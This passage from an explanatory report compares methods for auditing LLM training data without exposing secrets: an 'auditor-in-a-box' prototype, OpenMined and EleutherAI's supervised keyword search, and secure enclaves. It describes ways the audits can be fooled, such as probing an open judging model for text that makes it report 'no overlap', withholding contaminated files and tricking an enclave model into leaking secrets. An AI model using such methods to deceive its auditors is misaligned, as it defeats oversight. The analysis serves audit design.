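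Auditor-in-a-box, an open-source prototype from 2026, puts more emphasis on what the parties agree on beforehand. Both parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, each piece of code or prompt, and the permitted outputs. An ordinary program can then limit the output to a single bit whatever the language model does, which is a firmer guarantee than having a second model look for leaks.

The prototype uses an open model so that both sides can inspect it. But a developer can then experiment on its own copy until it finds text that makes the model output "no overlap", and put that text in its files. The design lets a party appeal if the model wrongly flags it, and publicly records failed appeals to discourage repeated probing. Appeals help with false alarms but can't help an auditor who doesn't know that the model has missed something.

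### Approved code on a private training set

Supervised access is simpler because the data stay with the developer and the evaluator sends code to run on them. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI, which hosted a private training set of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator wrote a search program using fake data with the same structure as the real documents. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the training set, and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

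The program searched for three relatively harmless biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones:

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The results for the two viruses were poor because the program was a simple keyword search, and a better program could have run in the same way. But the evaluator couldn't look at the documents to see what was going wrong, so OpenMined advises evaluators to test their methods thoroughly beforehand.

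This arrangement protects only the developer's secrets. EleutherAI could read the search terms, so an auditor who used the method to look for secret test questions would reveal them. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the approved code on the right data and reported the true result. EleutherAI lists providing evidence of this as future work. Supervised access therefore works best when the auditor's queries aren't secret and the developer has little reason to cheat.

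### The options compared

| Method | Who must be trusted | Against a malicious party | Scale | False inputs | Output leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party protocol | No outside company, but a mathematical problem must be hard | Needs a stronger version, with about five times the data in a large batch | Tens of thousands of passage comparisons, or short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model | Accepted | Whatever the result implies |
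| Enclave with agreed code | Chip maker, cloud company and all the software inside | Altered code fails attestation, but the host can stop the run | Models that fit on one H100, at nearly full speed | Accepted | Whatever the result implies |
| Schnabl and colleagues | The same, with Amazon as both chip maker and cloud company | The same, and users can check which model they are using | An 8-billion-parameter model at 1.84 tokens per second | Weights fixed, but their training data unknown | Whatever the published score implies |
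| Language model in an enclave | The same as for any enclave, plus the language model | Attackers can try to trick the model | Up to about 100,000 records | Fixed by a hash, but possibly false | The result, plus secrets in up to 5% of answers under attack |
| Supervised access | The developer | No protection for the evaluator | Ordinary computing speed | Accepted | The reviewed summary, and the evaluator's code |

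None of these methods solves the problems in the last two columns. If a developer removes the contaminated files before it uploads its training data, an enclave will sign a valid report on the rest. Duddu and He's system also signs a hash of each input, but this helps only if the owner has published a commitment to the true data. A party that submits invented strings such as xxCxx learns as much from an enclave as from a garbled circuit.

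The auditor-in-a-box proposal suggests combining the enclave with visits by a human auditor. The auditor would spend time inside the company to learn which data matter, then connect the enclave directly to the systems that hold them. The enclave would report one bit a week, and the auditor would return periodically to check that the company hadn't rerouted the data. This would make it much harder for the company to supply false inputs, at least between visits. However, 34 of these weekly answers could in theory reveal a ten-digit phone number.
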